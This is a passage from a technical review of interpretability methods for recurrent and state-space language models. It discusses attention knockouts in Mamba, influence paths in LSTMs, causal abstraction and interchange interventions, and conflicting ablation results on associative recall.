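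Sharma and colleagues saw a second drop when they blocked the subject in the earliest layers, and it probably has a similar cause. They suggest that in these layers the model is combining the tokens of a longer subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". Cutting links into the prompt's last token wouldn't interrupt that. Blocking only the subject's last token did the most harm around layers 20–21. They think the model needs to have recognized the whole name by then.

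### Does the convolution still leak?

In Endy and colleagues' design, some of a token's influence must get past the cut unless the relevant convolution weights happen to be zero. They list the convolution among the operations that act on each token independently, but it mixes neighbouring tokens. If each word of "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the convolution's window includes "Music" at "is", "owned" and "by", so the last position can still receive information about the subject through all three after the cut. Cutting the relation words can also remove some subject content, because the convolution has mixed it into their positions.

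Endy and colleagues support their method by showing that it reproduces patterns familiar from transformers. That is a reasonable sign that the cut removes something important. A leak doesn't undermine the drops they found, which would probably have been larger without it. But it does weaken their null results, and it explains how Sharma and colleagues' model could still refer to a token after a similar cut. Part of a token's influence can matter a great deal even though the rest is often enough to retrieve the answer. The two papers therefore disagree more about what counts as a successful knockout than about Mamba.

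Even a perfect cut would only block one position's influence on another, and a token's information may not stay at its own position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that an earlier layer can move two tokens' information into one position, where a later layer can process it without using earlier positions. If the position of "owned" already holds information about the subject by layer 30, cutting the link from "Music" to "by" in layers 40–48 leaves that copy intact. Editing several layers at once helps, but a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba, and Endy and colleagues recommend smaller windows for small models. When they tried windows of 1 to 15 layers, larger windows produced larger effects, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

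The model may also have a second way to reach the answer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* removed three recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-9B, the ones just before the attention layer that looks up an item in a list. That layer's attention to the right item fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer.

Large entries of $M$ do not reliably predict the effect of a knockout. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) finds an attention sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, where the first token's score in the hidden attention table rises with depth and, averaged over positions, exceeds that of every other token. Endy and colleagues cut the first token's links to the last token and found that their Mamba models, including Falcon-Mamba, did not depend strongly on them, although GPT-2 did. These findings are compatible because an entry of 5 that multiplies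 content of 0.01 contributes only 0.05, and later layers may not use even a large contribution. The knockout also tested only links to the last token, whereas the sink score is an average over many positions.

### The cut that raised the right answer to near certainty

Endy and colleagues got their strangest result when they cut the last token's link to itself. This removes the $C_tB_t$-type content, which the token writes to the state and reads back in the same step, but not what passes through the bypass term, the skip gate or the residual stream. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the cut lowered the probability of the right answer in some layers, then raised it sharply near the end of the network. When they cut the link in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. By cutting it in fewer layers at a time, they traced the rise to the final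 layer alone, and the rise did not occur in Mamba-2.

Endy and colleagues don't explain this, but the final layer may normally make the model less certain. Suppose the three leading candidates have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 66.5%. If an edit made all three logits five times as large, the same candidate would have 99.3%, without the model having any more information about the fact. The model already completed every test prompt correctly, so greater confidence in its top choice would always look like a better answer. A second test set, chosen separately for each model, also contained only prompts that the model completed correctly. Making the same cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would settle the question. If the cut also raises the wrong answer to near certainty, it affects the model's confidence and not its information about the fact.

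### Cutting only the slow channels

The formula has a decay factor for each channel, so a knockout can also target channels by how long they retain information. Endy and colleagues ranked the channels by the learned part of the decay, $\bar A$ in their notation, which the layer raises to the power of the step size $\Delta$. They called the slowest-decaying third context-dependent and the fastest-decaying third context-independent, then cut the links from the subject to the last token in one group at a time. Cutting the slow third did about as much harm as cutting every channel, while cutting the fast third did little or no harm.

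The decay rates partly explain this result. After five tokens, a channel with a gate of 0.5 retains 3% of what the subject wrote to it, and one with a gate of 0.99 retains 95%, so there was hardly anything in the fast channels to cut. The result also shows that the slow third of the channels carries most of the subject information that the last token uses directly. The decay rates alone couldn't establish this, because a slow channel might have held something irrelevant.

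However, the ranking does not account for the step size $\Delta$. A "slow" channel with a base of 0.9 keeps only 35% of its content over a token with $\Delta = 10$, while a "fast" one with a base of 0.5 keeps 99% over a token with $\Delta = 0.01$. Sorting channels by the decay they actually apply between the subject and the last token would be a more precise test. The pattern was also specific to links from the subject. Cutting slow and fast channels had similar effects for links from the relation words, the first token or the last token.

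### Following a number through an LSTM

The same unrolling gives an LSTM's cell state as a sum of writes, each multiplied by the later forget gates. But each token's write can also depend on earlier tokens, because $h$ feeds into the next step. In "The boys near the car", the term for "near" includes some of the influence of "boys", which can't be removed exactly because it passes through sigmoids and tanh.

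Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, divided the influence by route instead. They studied the same English LSTM as Lakretz and colleagues. Their output measure $q$ was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To isolate grammatical number, they took the point halfway between the network's input vectors for "boy" and "boys" as a number-neutral word, and moved the input gradually from there to the real word. By the chain rule, the resulting change in $q$ is a sum over all paths through the unrolled network:

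$$q(w)-q(w^0)=\sum_{p}\,(w-w^0)\cdot\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\prod_{(a\to b)\in p}\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}\Bigr]$$

Here $w$ is the sentence with the real subject and $w^0$ is the one with the neutral subject. Each path $p$ runs through particular gates, candidates and cells. The path's influence is the product of the slopes from each quantity to the next, averaged as the input moves from $w^0$ to $w$.

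One path had the largest positive influence in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer's candidate, cell and output, passes to the second layer's candidate and cell, stays in that cell until the verb, and leaves through the output. Its share of all positive influence shrinks as the sentence grows:

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
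|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| a phrase such as "near the car" | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| such a phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

Even 3% is a large share for one path among 41,561. But the other paths carry the remaining 97% of the positive influence, so Lu and colleagues go too far when they call the contribution of those paths insignificant.

Two of the 650 units in the second-layer cell stood out, the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found by silencing units. Here both units mattered for singular and plural subjects, even when the verb directly followed the subject. Silencing had tied each unit to only one grammatical number and had barely affected these short sentences. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero, the value to which silencing sets a unit, may not be neutral for these units. The backup from other units is enough to explain the difference on short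 sentences, because a path can carry influence even when the network would work without it.

The method also distinguishes whether an intervening noun causes errors by weakening the subject's signal or by sending a competing one. The results favour competition, because the main path's share was the same whether or not the noun matched the subject in number, and a similar path from the noun pushed the verb towards the noun's number.

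To test the paths by intervention, Lu and colleagues let only chosen candidates vary with the sentence and fixed all other gates and candidates at their averages. They also did the reverse, fixing only the candidates on a chosen path. Guessing would score 50%:

| What varies with the sentence | Accuracy, phrase | Accuracy, phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 87% | 96% |
| everything except the noun's main path | 93% | 99% |
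| everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| only the noun's main path | 48% | 50% |

Without the subject's path, the model's accuracy is close to chance. That path alone recovers only about half of the accuracy above chance in the first group of sentences and two fifths in the second, so the other gates and candidates must also respond to the sentence. Fixing the noun's candidates improves accuracy, mostly in sentences where the noun's number differs from the subject's. This edit replaces what the model writes to its state at the noun, so it can affect every later word, not only the verb.

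### What the slopes leave out

Influence paths track only what differs between "boy" and "boys", so a gate that has the same value for both is assigned no influence, even if it is necessary. For example, if a forget gate is 0.95 in both cases, all the influence runs through the cell, yet closing the gate would erase the grammatical number.

When a gate and a state change together, the method has to divide their joint effect. In the earlier example, an edit raised the state from 0 to 1 and opened the next gate from 0 to 1, so the output rose by 1. If both rise at the same rate, the slopes give each route a share of 0.5, but blocking either route would have removed the whole effect. The shares add up to the correct total, so they are useful for tallying contributions, but they don't predict the effect of cutting one route.

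Averaging the gradients over the whole move from the neutral word is more reliable than using a single gradient, which can be nearly zero at a saturated gate. But the neutral word doesn't correspond to any real word, and the network may behave unusually near it. The method also becomes harder to use as the distance between subject and verb increases, because the number of paths grows exponentially with that distance. Lu and colleagues expect the main path's share to keep shrinking, perhaps until no single path stands out.

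## When does an intervention show that the network carries out a given algorithm?

Lu and colleagues' paths show where information about grammatical number flows in an LSTM, but not what rule the network applies to it. To support a claim about the rule, a researcher has to write it down as an algorithm, work out what each edit to the network should do if the network follows that algorithm, and check whether the edits have those effects. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a network and an algorithm match in this way.

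### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The test has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model with the variables $x$, $y$, $z$, $S$ and the output.
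2. Choose a map that says which of the network's internal numbers stand for $S$. Call this place $L$.
3. Take a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, give $S$ the value it has for the source. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input, but copy in the values at $L$ from its run on the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

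If $L$ held only $x$ instead, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if $L$ held the complete sum, the network would output 15. Zeroing $L$ would probably make the answer wrong in all three cases, so the result wouldn't show which case is true.

The hypothesis holds if the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs. In general, let $\tau$ translate the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate each edit $i$ to the network $N$ into an edit to the algorithm $A$. The requirement is

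$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls a pair of translations that meets this requirement an exact transformation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own block of the network's numbers, with no overlap between blocks.

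Trained networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

An ordinary ablation is the weakest case of this scheme. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat it as a test of a three-variable algorithm, in which the output depends on the input and on a switch that keeps or removes the component. This algorithm does not specify what the component computes from the input, so every more detailed algorithm that needs the component would pass the same test.

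### What recurrence adds

In a recurrent network, an edited state is also the starting point for everything the network does next. Suppose the network updates its state by $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and the algorithm updates its variable by $n_t = A(n_{t-1}, x_t)$. If an edit $e$ to the state corresponds to a change $\varepsilon$ to the variable, then for every next input $x$ we need

$$\tau\bigl(F(e(h), x)\bigr) = A\bigl(\varepsilon(\tau(h)), x\bigr)$$

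Under the *commuting condition*, editing the network's state and then updating it must give the same value as changing the algorithm's variable and then updating that, and the outputs must also agree. If the condition holds for every state the network can reach, including edited states, it also holds at all later steps, because each update starts from the state the last one produced. An experiment covers only a sample of states, so the researcher has to follow each edit through later steps and check that the condition still holds.

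Checking only the next output after an intervention can be misleading. A swap can change that output exactly as if the count had changed, but one step later the network can rebuild the old count from a second copy, like the unit that recovered from an edit by following its neighbour. Liu and Chen's test of velocity patches was harder because it required the patches to redirect 12 predicted steps.

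If a researcher swaps the whole state of a network with one recurrent layer, the network will do exactly what it would have done after the source input. If the network already solves the task, the swap must therefore succeed, whatever algorithm the network uses. A swap is evidence about the algorithm only if it replaces part of the state and leaves the rest unchanged.

### A counter

Suppose a network has the cell $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + w_t$, where the forget gate $f_t$ is always 1, the write $w_t$ equals the input $x_t$, and the readout is $c_t$. The proposed algorithm is a counter, $n_t = n_{t-1} + x_t$.

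The base inputs are +1, +1, −1, +1, which give counts of 1, 2, 1 and 2. The source inputs are +1, +1, +1, +1, which give 1, 2, 3 and 4. At step 4 the researcher edits the base run, and the next input is −1:

| Edit at step 4 | Output at step 4 | Output at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| state copied from the source | 4 | 3 |
| write copied from the source | 2 | 1 |
| readout copied from the source | 4 | 1 |
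| forget gate closed | 1 | 0 |

We can use the step-numbered settings of Gladyshev and colleagues to state what the algorithm predicts for each row. In their notation, the state swap corresponds to $do(n^4 \leftarrow 4)$, which sets the count to 4 at step 4. The counter then predicts 4 followed by 3, which matches the observed result.

The result of swapping the writes at step 4 also matches the counter, but this tests nothing because both runs write +1 at that step. The writes differ at step 3, so swapping them there does test the network, which must produce counts of 3, 4 and 3 at steps 3 to 5 if it implements this counter.

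The readout swap needs a separate variable for the displayed value. When that variable is set to 4, the predicted outputs are 4 and then 1, which match the network's. If the researcher had instead matched the readout to the count itself, the prediction would have been 4 and then 3, and the mismatch in the second output would have looked like evidence that the network doesn't count. Gladyshev and colleagues' definition of a cause at a given step makes the same distinction, because it requires that some other value would have prevented the outcome. The count at step 4 is a cause of the output at step 5, but the displayed value at step 4 is not, since no change to it would affect that output.

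Closing the forget gate deletes the old count of 1 and then adds the new +1. This is a reset, and the counter contains no resets, so it doesn't predict the result. We could note afterwards that the outputs match $do(n^4 \leftarrow 1)$, but nothing in the counter says that this edit sets the count to 1. To predict it, we have to extend the algorithm:

$$n_t = k_t\,n_{t-1} + x_t$$

Here $k_t$ is normally 1, and closing the gate corresponds to $do(k^4 \leftarrow 0)$. Since $k_t$ multiplies the old count, testing the extended version also requires editing the gate and the state together.

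The extension is more convincing if the network sometimes closes the gate by itself, for instance at a symbol that marks a new sequence. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a counter that at each step below 9 may either go up by one or return to 0. Both a network that never resets and one that resets at random are consistent with this model, so agreement with it would be weak evidence. Agreement with an algorithm that specifies when the reset happens would be stronger evidence, because more possible results would contradict it.

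Even the successful state swap doesn't rule out a different algorithm. A network could keep one total for the +1s and another for the −1s and output the difference. At step 4, its totals would be 3 and 1 in the base run and 4 and 0 in the source run. Swapping both totals into the base run would give outputs of 4 and then 3, the same as swapping a single count. Swapping only the first total would give 4 − 1 = 3 and then 2. The two-total algorithm predicts these outputs, but the single-count algorithm can't describe this swap because it has no separate total for the +1s.

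### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested much the same pair of algorithms on trained networks. Their networks read between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols and then a trigger symbol, and had to produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. The demonstration and response symbols were different in one version of the task and identical in another. All the networks they analysed solved their task more than 99% of the time.

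One candidate, the up-down program, keeps a single count that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response. The other, the up-up program, counts the demonstration and response separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs also track which phase they are in.

Neither program says which numbers in a 128-number state hold its variables. To find them, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state. After the rotation, one group of coordinates should hold the variable and the rest everything else. They took one step from each of two sequences, swapped only that group of coordinates, rotated back, and let the network continue. A swap succeeded only if the network got every later symbol that the task determines right, including where to stop. They also tried general invertible linear maps, which can stretch and shear the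 state as well as rotate it. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Network and map | Count, different symbols | Count, same symbol | Demonstration count, different symbols | Demonstration count, same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 94.6 | 37.0 | 48.1 | 25.0 |
| GRU, linear | 99.1 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| LSTM, rotation | 99.3 | 95.8 | 54.2 | 86.0 |
| LSTM, linear | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

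With rotations and different symbols, the up-down program fits both kinds of network clearly better than the other program does. With a single symbol, neither program fits the GRU. With linear maps, both programs fit almost everything, so a high score does not distinguish between them.

A little algebra shows what the linear maps add. For a variable that takes up one coordinate, every such swap has the form

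$$h' = h + \bigl(r\cdot h_{\text{source}} - r\cdot h\bigr)\,u, \qquad r\cdot u = 1$$

The swap reads the variable's value along direction $r$ and writes the difference along direction $u$. These directions must be the same under a rotation but can differ under a general linear map, so with a general linear map the swap can also change something other than the variable it reads.

Suppose a network counts down the responses it still owes, and also keeps a record of the original total that it never uses. After five demonstrations and two responses, the record is 5 and the remaining count is 3. Now swap in a demonstration count of 7. The up-up program predicts that 7 − 2 = 5 responses remain:

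| Swap | Record | Remaining | Matches the up-up program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 3 | – |
| read and write the record | 7 | 3 | no |
| read the record, write both | 7 | 5 | yes |

The last swap keeps matching at every later step, because the network counts down from 5 as it would from any 5, so the commuting condition doesn't rule it out. This doesn't make the up-up program wrong about this network. The record and the remaining count determine the response count (7 − 5 = 2), so the two programs describe the same states in different coordinates. The up-down program is more economical if deleting the record changes nothing, because the network then needs only the remaining count.

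The linear results may be more a failure to distinguish between two descriptions than a mistake. Grant and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that one can compute the up-down count from the two up-up counts. They didn't check whether their GRUs keep an unused record, but they did show that linear maps fit some programs better than others. A third program, which serves as a negative control, advances in steps whose size depends on the total. It reached 72.2% in the GRU with different symbols and 89.4% in the one with a single symbol, and the second figure is high enough to be a concern.

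The choice of map can also cause a test to miss an algorithm. In a small LSTM with 20 numbers per state vector, two units visibly followed the count. Swapping both units gave the predicted output only 39.9% of the time, while swapping the values along a single learned linear direction did so 82.6% of the time. Anyone who had tried only the two units might have concluded that the network had no count.

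These experiments give limited evidence about the inside of the network, for two reasons. First, in the LSTMs, the researchers joined the cell and the hidden state into one list before searching, so the scores don't show which of the two holds the count. Second, the count doesn't behave quite like a variable in a program, which would work equally well at every value. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. This may be partly because small numbers were more common in training, both for the networks and for the maps.

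The clearest result comes from a comparison with two-layer transformers that solved the same task. When the researchers replaced the transformers' entire state at the latest position after the first layer, the output still followed the original sequence in 96.4% of cases. The same swap in a one-layer GRU would have had to change the output. The transformers carry no running count and seem to recompute the answer at every step by adding up the earlier symbols, partly with the help of position. Networks with the same behaviour can therefore carry out different algorithms, and here the intervention reveals the difference.

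### Sequences stored by magnitude

A swap can also fail because the network stores the variable in a form that the map can't express. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read a sequence of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat it. The obvious hypothesis is that the state has a separate variable for each position.

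Researchers tested this by editing the GRU's state once, after it had read the whole sequence. Suppose the target is "b d a c". The base sequence has wrong tokens only in the first and third positions, and the source sequence has the right tokens there but random tokens elsewhere. Replacing the parts of the base's state for those two positions with the source's should make the network produce the whole target. To find these parts, the researchers learned a rotation of the state and which rotated coordinates belonged to each position. The swap worked in large GRUs and failed completely in small ones.

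The second hypothesis was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, which would help a network that uses the token it has just produced to find the next. This accounted for the medium-sized networks. In the smallest networks, the update gates closed gradually in all units together as the sequence went on. That suggested a third hypothesis, that the network marks a token's position by how much the token contributes to the state.

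A toy version needs only one number. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and write the three positions at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1 - 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91$$

The state is 0.91, and its positive sign gives the first token, A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, whose sign gives B, and adding back 0.1 leaves 0.01, which gives A. To change the second token to A, an experimenter adds 0.2 to the original state, making it 1.11. Swapping a direction could not change that token alone, because the only direction holds all three tokens.

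Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network peels off one layer at a time. For the trained GRUs, they learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and edited the state by

$$h' = h + s_j\odot(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

The scale contains a term that grows or shrinks exponentially with position. The table gives the share of edits, in per cent, after which the network produced the intended sequence:

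| Numbers in the state | Swap of single positions | Swap of neighbouring pairs | Change by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The small GRUs store a token for each position, even though the linear swaps scored zero. The researchers suggest that the networks save space by using magnitude to mark the position. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, which is a lot for 64 numbers to represent separately, but with magnitudes the network needs only 30 directions, one for each token.

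Two controls make the result more credible. When the researchers held constant the parameters that let the scale follow its learned pattern over positions, accuracy fell to 21%. Linear swaps did work in small GRUs trained without feeding each output back in, so the search method doesn't fail simply because a network is small.

In the bottom rows, however, changing tokens by magnitude also worked in the largest GRUs, which freeze different units at different positions and have a good linear code. Csordás and colleagues think the learned scales can imitate this pattern of closing gates. Whatever the reason, a successful edit doesn't establish that the network uses the code on which the edit was based.

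This task also shows why the later steps matter. If the experimenter changes the seventh token, only the seventh output should change, so someone who measured just the next output would miss the effect.

### When the map can be anything

If small GRUs need a non-linear map, why not always allow one? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any network can match any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

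- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always leave different internal states.
- Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

If every input leaves the network in a different state, the state identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself by recovering the input from the state, computing the value of the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, setting the network to whichever state produces the predicted output.

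Experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on inputs not used to fit it. On a task that involves comparing two pairs of objects, the map scored over 80% in a small network with random, untrained weights. On a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, it scored 100% in untrained language models. Linear maps scored close to 100% only once the language model was fully trained.

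By contrast, Geiger and colleagues had earlier swapped whole vectors and allowed no learned map. They used a hard test of logical inference, on which a bidirectional LSTM scored 46% and the transformer BERT 88%. They found part of the expected algorithm in BERT and none of it in the LSTM. With swaps restricted in this way, they could distinguish a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

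None of the networks Sutter and colleagues studied was recurrent. For recurrent networks, a natural restriction is to use the same map at every time step, as Grant and colleagues did, but I don't think this is enough on its own.

If every history leaves the network in a distinct state, an unrestricted map can assign each state the count for its history. A swap can then put the network in any state with the right count, and a network that solves the task will continue correctly from there.

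In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept the theorem's conclusion for their own minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, because even a contrived map gives real control over the network. But they argue that not every such match explains much. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, and a contrived map helps little with either.

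If a GRU really counts, a map fitted on counts up to 10 should also work for counts from 11 to 20, and should still work if the network later learns a new demonstration symbol. These predictions are testable, but Grant and colleagues drew the swaps for fitting and testing from the same range of counts, so their scores don't show whether a map generalizes in this way. Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees a map only for the inputs it covers, and it doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data.

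The other defence is to restrict the form of the map, but a strictly linear test would have missed the stored sequence in the small GRUs. Csordás and colleagues' edit is a reasonable compromise. It has a specific form that they derived from the gates, though it isn't a swap of linear directions, and it failed when they removed the part that the hypothesis depends on.

### Spurious pathways

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can misleadingly pass the swap test by joining two directions that the network never connects. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output.

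Their thought experiment concerns a language model that handles English normally but has one extra unit, which records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and connects to nothing. The false algorithm says that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Write the state as (gender, number), with −1 for masculine and singular and +1 for feminine and plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (+1, −1). Now use the earlier formula, reading along gender and writing along both:

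$$(-1,-1) + \bigl(1-(-1)\bigr)\,(1,1) = (1,1)$$

Replacing the "gender" of "the man" with that of "the woman" makes the verb plural, as the false algorithm predicts, even though the gender unit has no effect in the original model.

The same method worked in a real model, the transformer Pythia-1B, where a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can create such links.

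The mistake in this example is easy to spot because the unedited model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A false algorithm is harder to rule out when it gives the right answers. A plausible algorithm for two-digit addition checks whether the units digits add up to more than 9 and carries a one if they do. Under this algorithm, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should give 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations couldn't produce this result reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

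Is the carry variable real? Three checks suggest that the map created it:

- Deleting the two-dimensional plane that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average.
- When the researchers moved the state around this plane, the inputs differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
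- The direction that separates carrying from not carrying could also drive changes to the answer other than 10, which a carry should never cause.

Together, the deletion result and the geometry are strong evidence that the model adds without using this variable. The deletion result alone isn't decisive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one.

Researchers also disagree about whether an edit has to stay within the directions a network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can create an illusion by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't make an edit spurious. Sutter and colleagues object that the network doesn't connect the two directions in their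 examples. These examples partly avoid Wu and colleagues' reply, since both directions can be active in normal use.

They tested only transformers, but the formula applies equally to a recurrent state. Following the output for longer wouldn't expose the problem, because once the edit has put a network into an ordinary "plural" state, the network will keep treating the subject as plural. A better check is to change the input without editing the state. If the network computes the number from the gender, changing "man" to "woman" should move the state along the number direction without using the map. The same test would show whether a GRU's demonstration count feeds its decision to stop or whether the network uses a different count for that decision.

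## Why have ablation studies disagreed about the same mechanism?

Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the gates of the LSTM, Mamba's short convolution, and the first layer of Mamba-370M. Most of these disagreements disappear when we compare what each experiment changed. Researchers edited pieces of different sizes at different tokens, used different replacements, and only sometimes retrained the network afterwards. One disagreement, about whether Mamba can learn to recall without its convolution, looks real.

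### Does Mamba use induction?

In an associative recall test, the model reads key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to give the matching value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3. Two-layer transformers usually solve this by *induction*. The first layer copies information about each key to the position of its value, so the position of "3" also records that C came before it. At the final C, the second layer attends to the position with that record and copies the value from there.

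Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested whether other architectures do the same. They trained small two-layer models on texts with 32 key-value pairs, then corrupted the relevant key so the models could no longer answer, and restored the second layer's original input at one token. If restoring it at the value repairs the answer, the first layer must have moved key information there, as induction requires. If restoring it at the query (the repeated key at the end) repairs the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value.

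The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the largest models. Based is a hybrid of short convolutions and linear attention.

| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
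| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

On this evidence, Mamba retrieves the value directly in its first layer rather than using induction. Results from one-layer models support this. A one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, while a one-layer transformer failed.

But the second layer's input contains only what the first layer has output, so the null result at the value can't rule out that the first layer links key and value in its state without yet outputting the link. It could do this much as layer 39 of Mamba-370M stores a name many tokens before outputting it.

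Arora and colleagues patched inside the layers, at the output of the short convolution. In nine of their ten Mamba models that had learned the task at least partly, the first layer's convolution moved the key information to the next key rather than to the value. In "A 2 C 3", the convolution's four-token window at C also covers A and 2, so the layer can store that pair when it reaches C. The patch tracked only the key, so the value's presence at C is an inference. In the tenth model, the second layer's convolution moved the key information to the value.

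The paper defines induction as two stages: associating a key with its value and retrieving that value. By that definition, Mamba uses induction within a single layer. The two results are compatible because the first patch tests what passes between layers, while the second tests a step inside one layer.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how one layer can do both stages. In their simplified Mamba, which has no decay, the convolution joins each token $x_s$ to the token before it, and the state stores $x_s$ under that earlier token. When the query $q$ arrives, the output is

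$$y = \sum_s x_s\,(x_{s-1}\cdot q)$$

If all token vectors are orthogonal, every term is zero except the one whose preceding token matches the query, so the output is the right value. Realistic models have to compress the vectors, so the other terms add noise. For reliable recall, the state size must grow in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. When Koren and colleagues projected a trained model's state back onto the vocabulary, the text's pattern of keys and values became visible.

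This circuit joins the key and value at the value, one token earlier than in most of the models that Arora and colleagues patched. The width of the convolution may explain the difference. The circuit needs a width of only 2, which can't reach from one key to the next. Arora and colleagues' models could also learn the task with a width of 2, so they don't need to use the next key, though a wider convolution lets them.

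### Can Mamba recall without a convolution?

Arora and colleagues also trained new models with narrower convolutions or none. Performance on associative recall dropped to near zero at widths below 2, where the convolution no longer sees the previous token. They concluded that Mamba needs its short convolution for this task.

The result was different on a second task, associative treecall, in which a random grammar generates a tree of symbols and the model must name a symbol's parent. The key and value need not be neighbours. A similar problem in English is to read "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and say who ate the chicken. Without a convolution, the largest Mamba still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based (92.2%). On this task, restoring the second layer's input at the value repaired most of the damage from a corrupted key, so these models had learned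 two-layer induction, as transformers do.

On the tree task, models without a convolution scored about as well as the standard Mamba but found a different solution from the standard model, which mostly retrieved the answer within one layer. The task can therefore be solved without a convolution, but the scores alone don't show whether the standard model uses the one it has.

The failure on ordinary associative recall is harder to reconcile with other work. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained one-layer models on a version with several queries per text:

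| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without the skip gate | 98% |
| Transformer | 2% |
| Transformer with a convolution on keys or values | 99% |
| Transformer with a convolution on queries only | 2% |

The transformer results fit the account of induction, since a convolution helps when it changes what the layer stores or matches against, but not when it changes the query. But the second row contradicts the claim that Mamba needs a convolution. This is a real conflict because both teams trained Mamba without a convolution on nearly the same task, and only one team's models learned the task.

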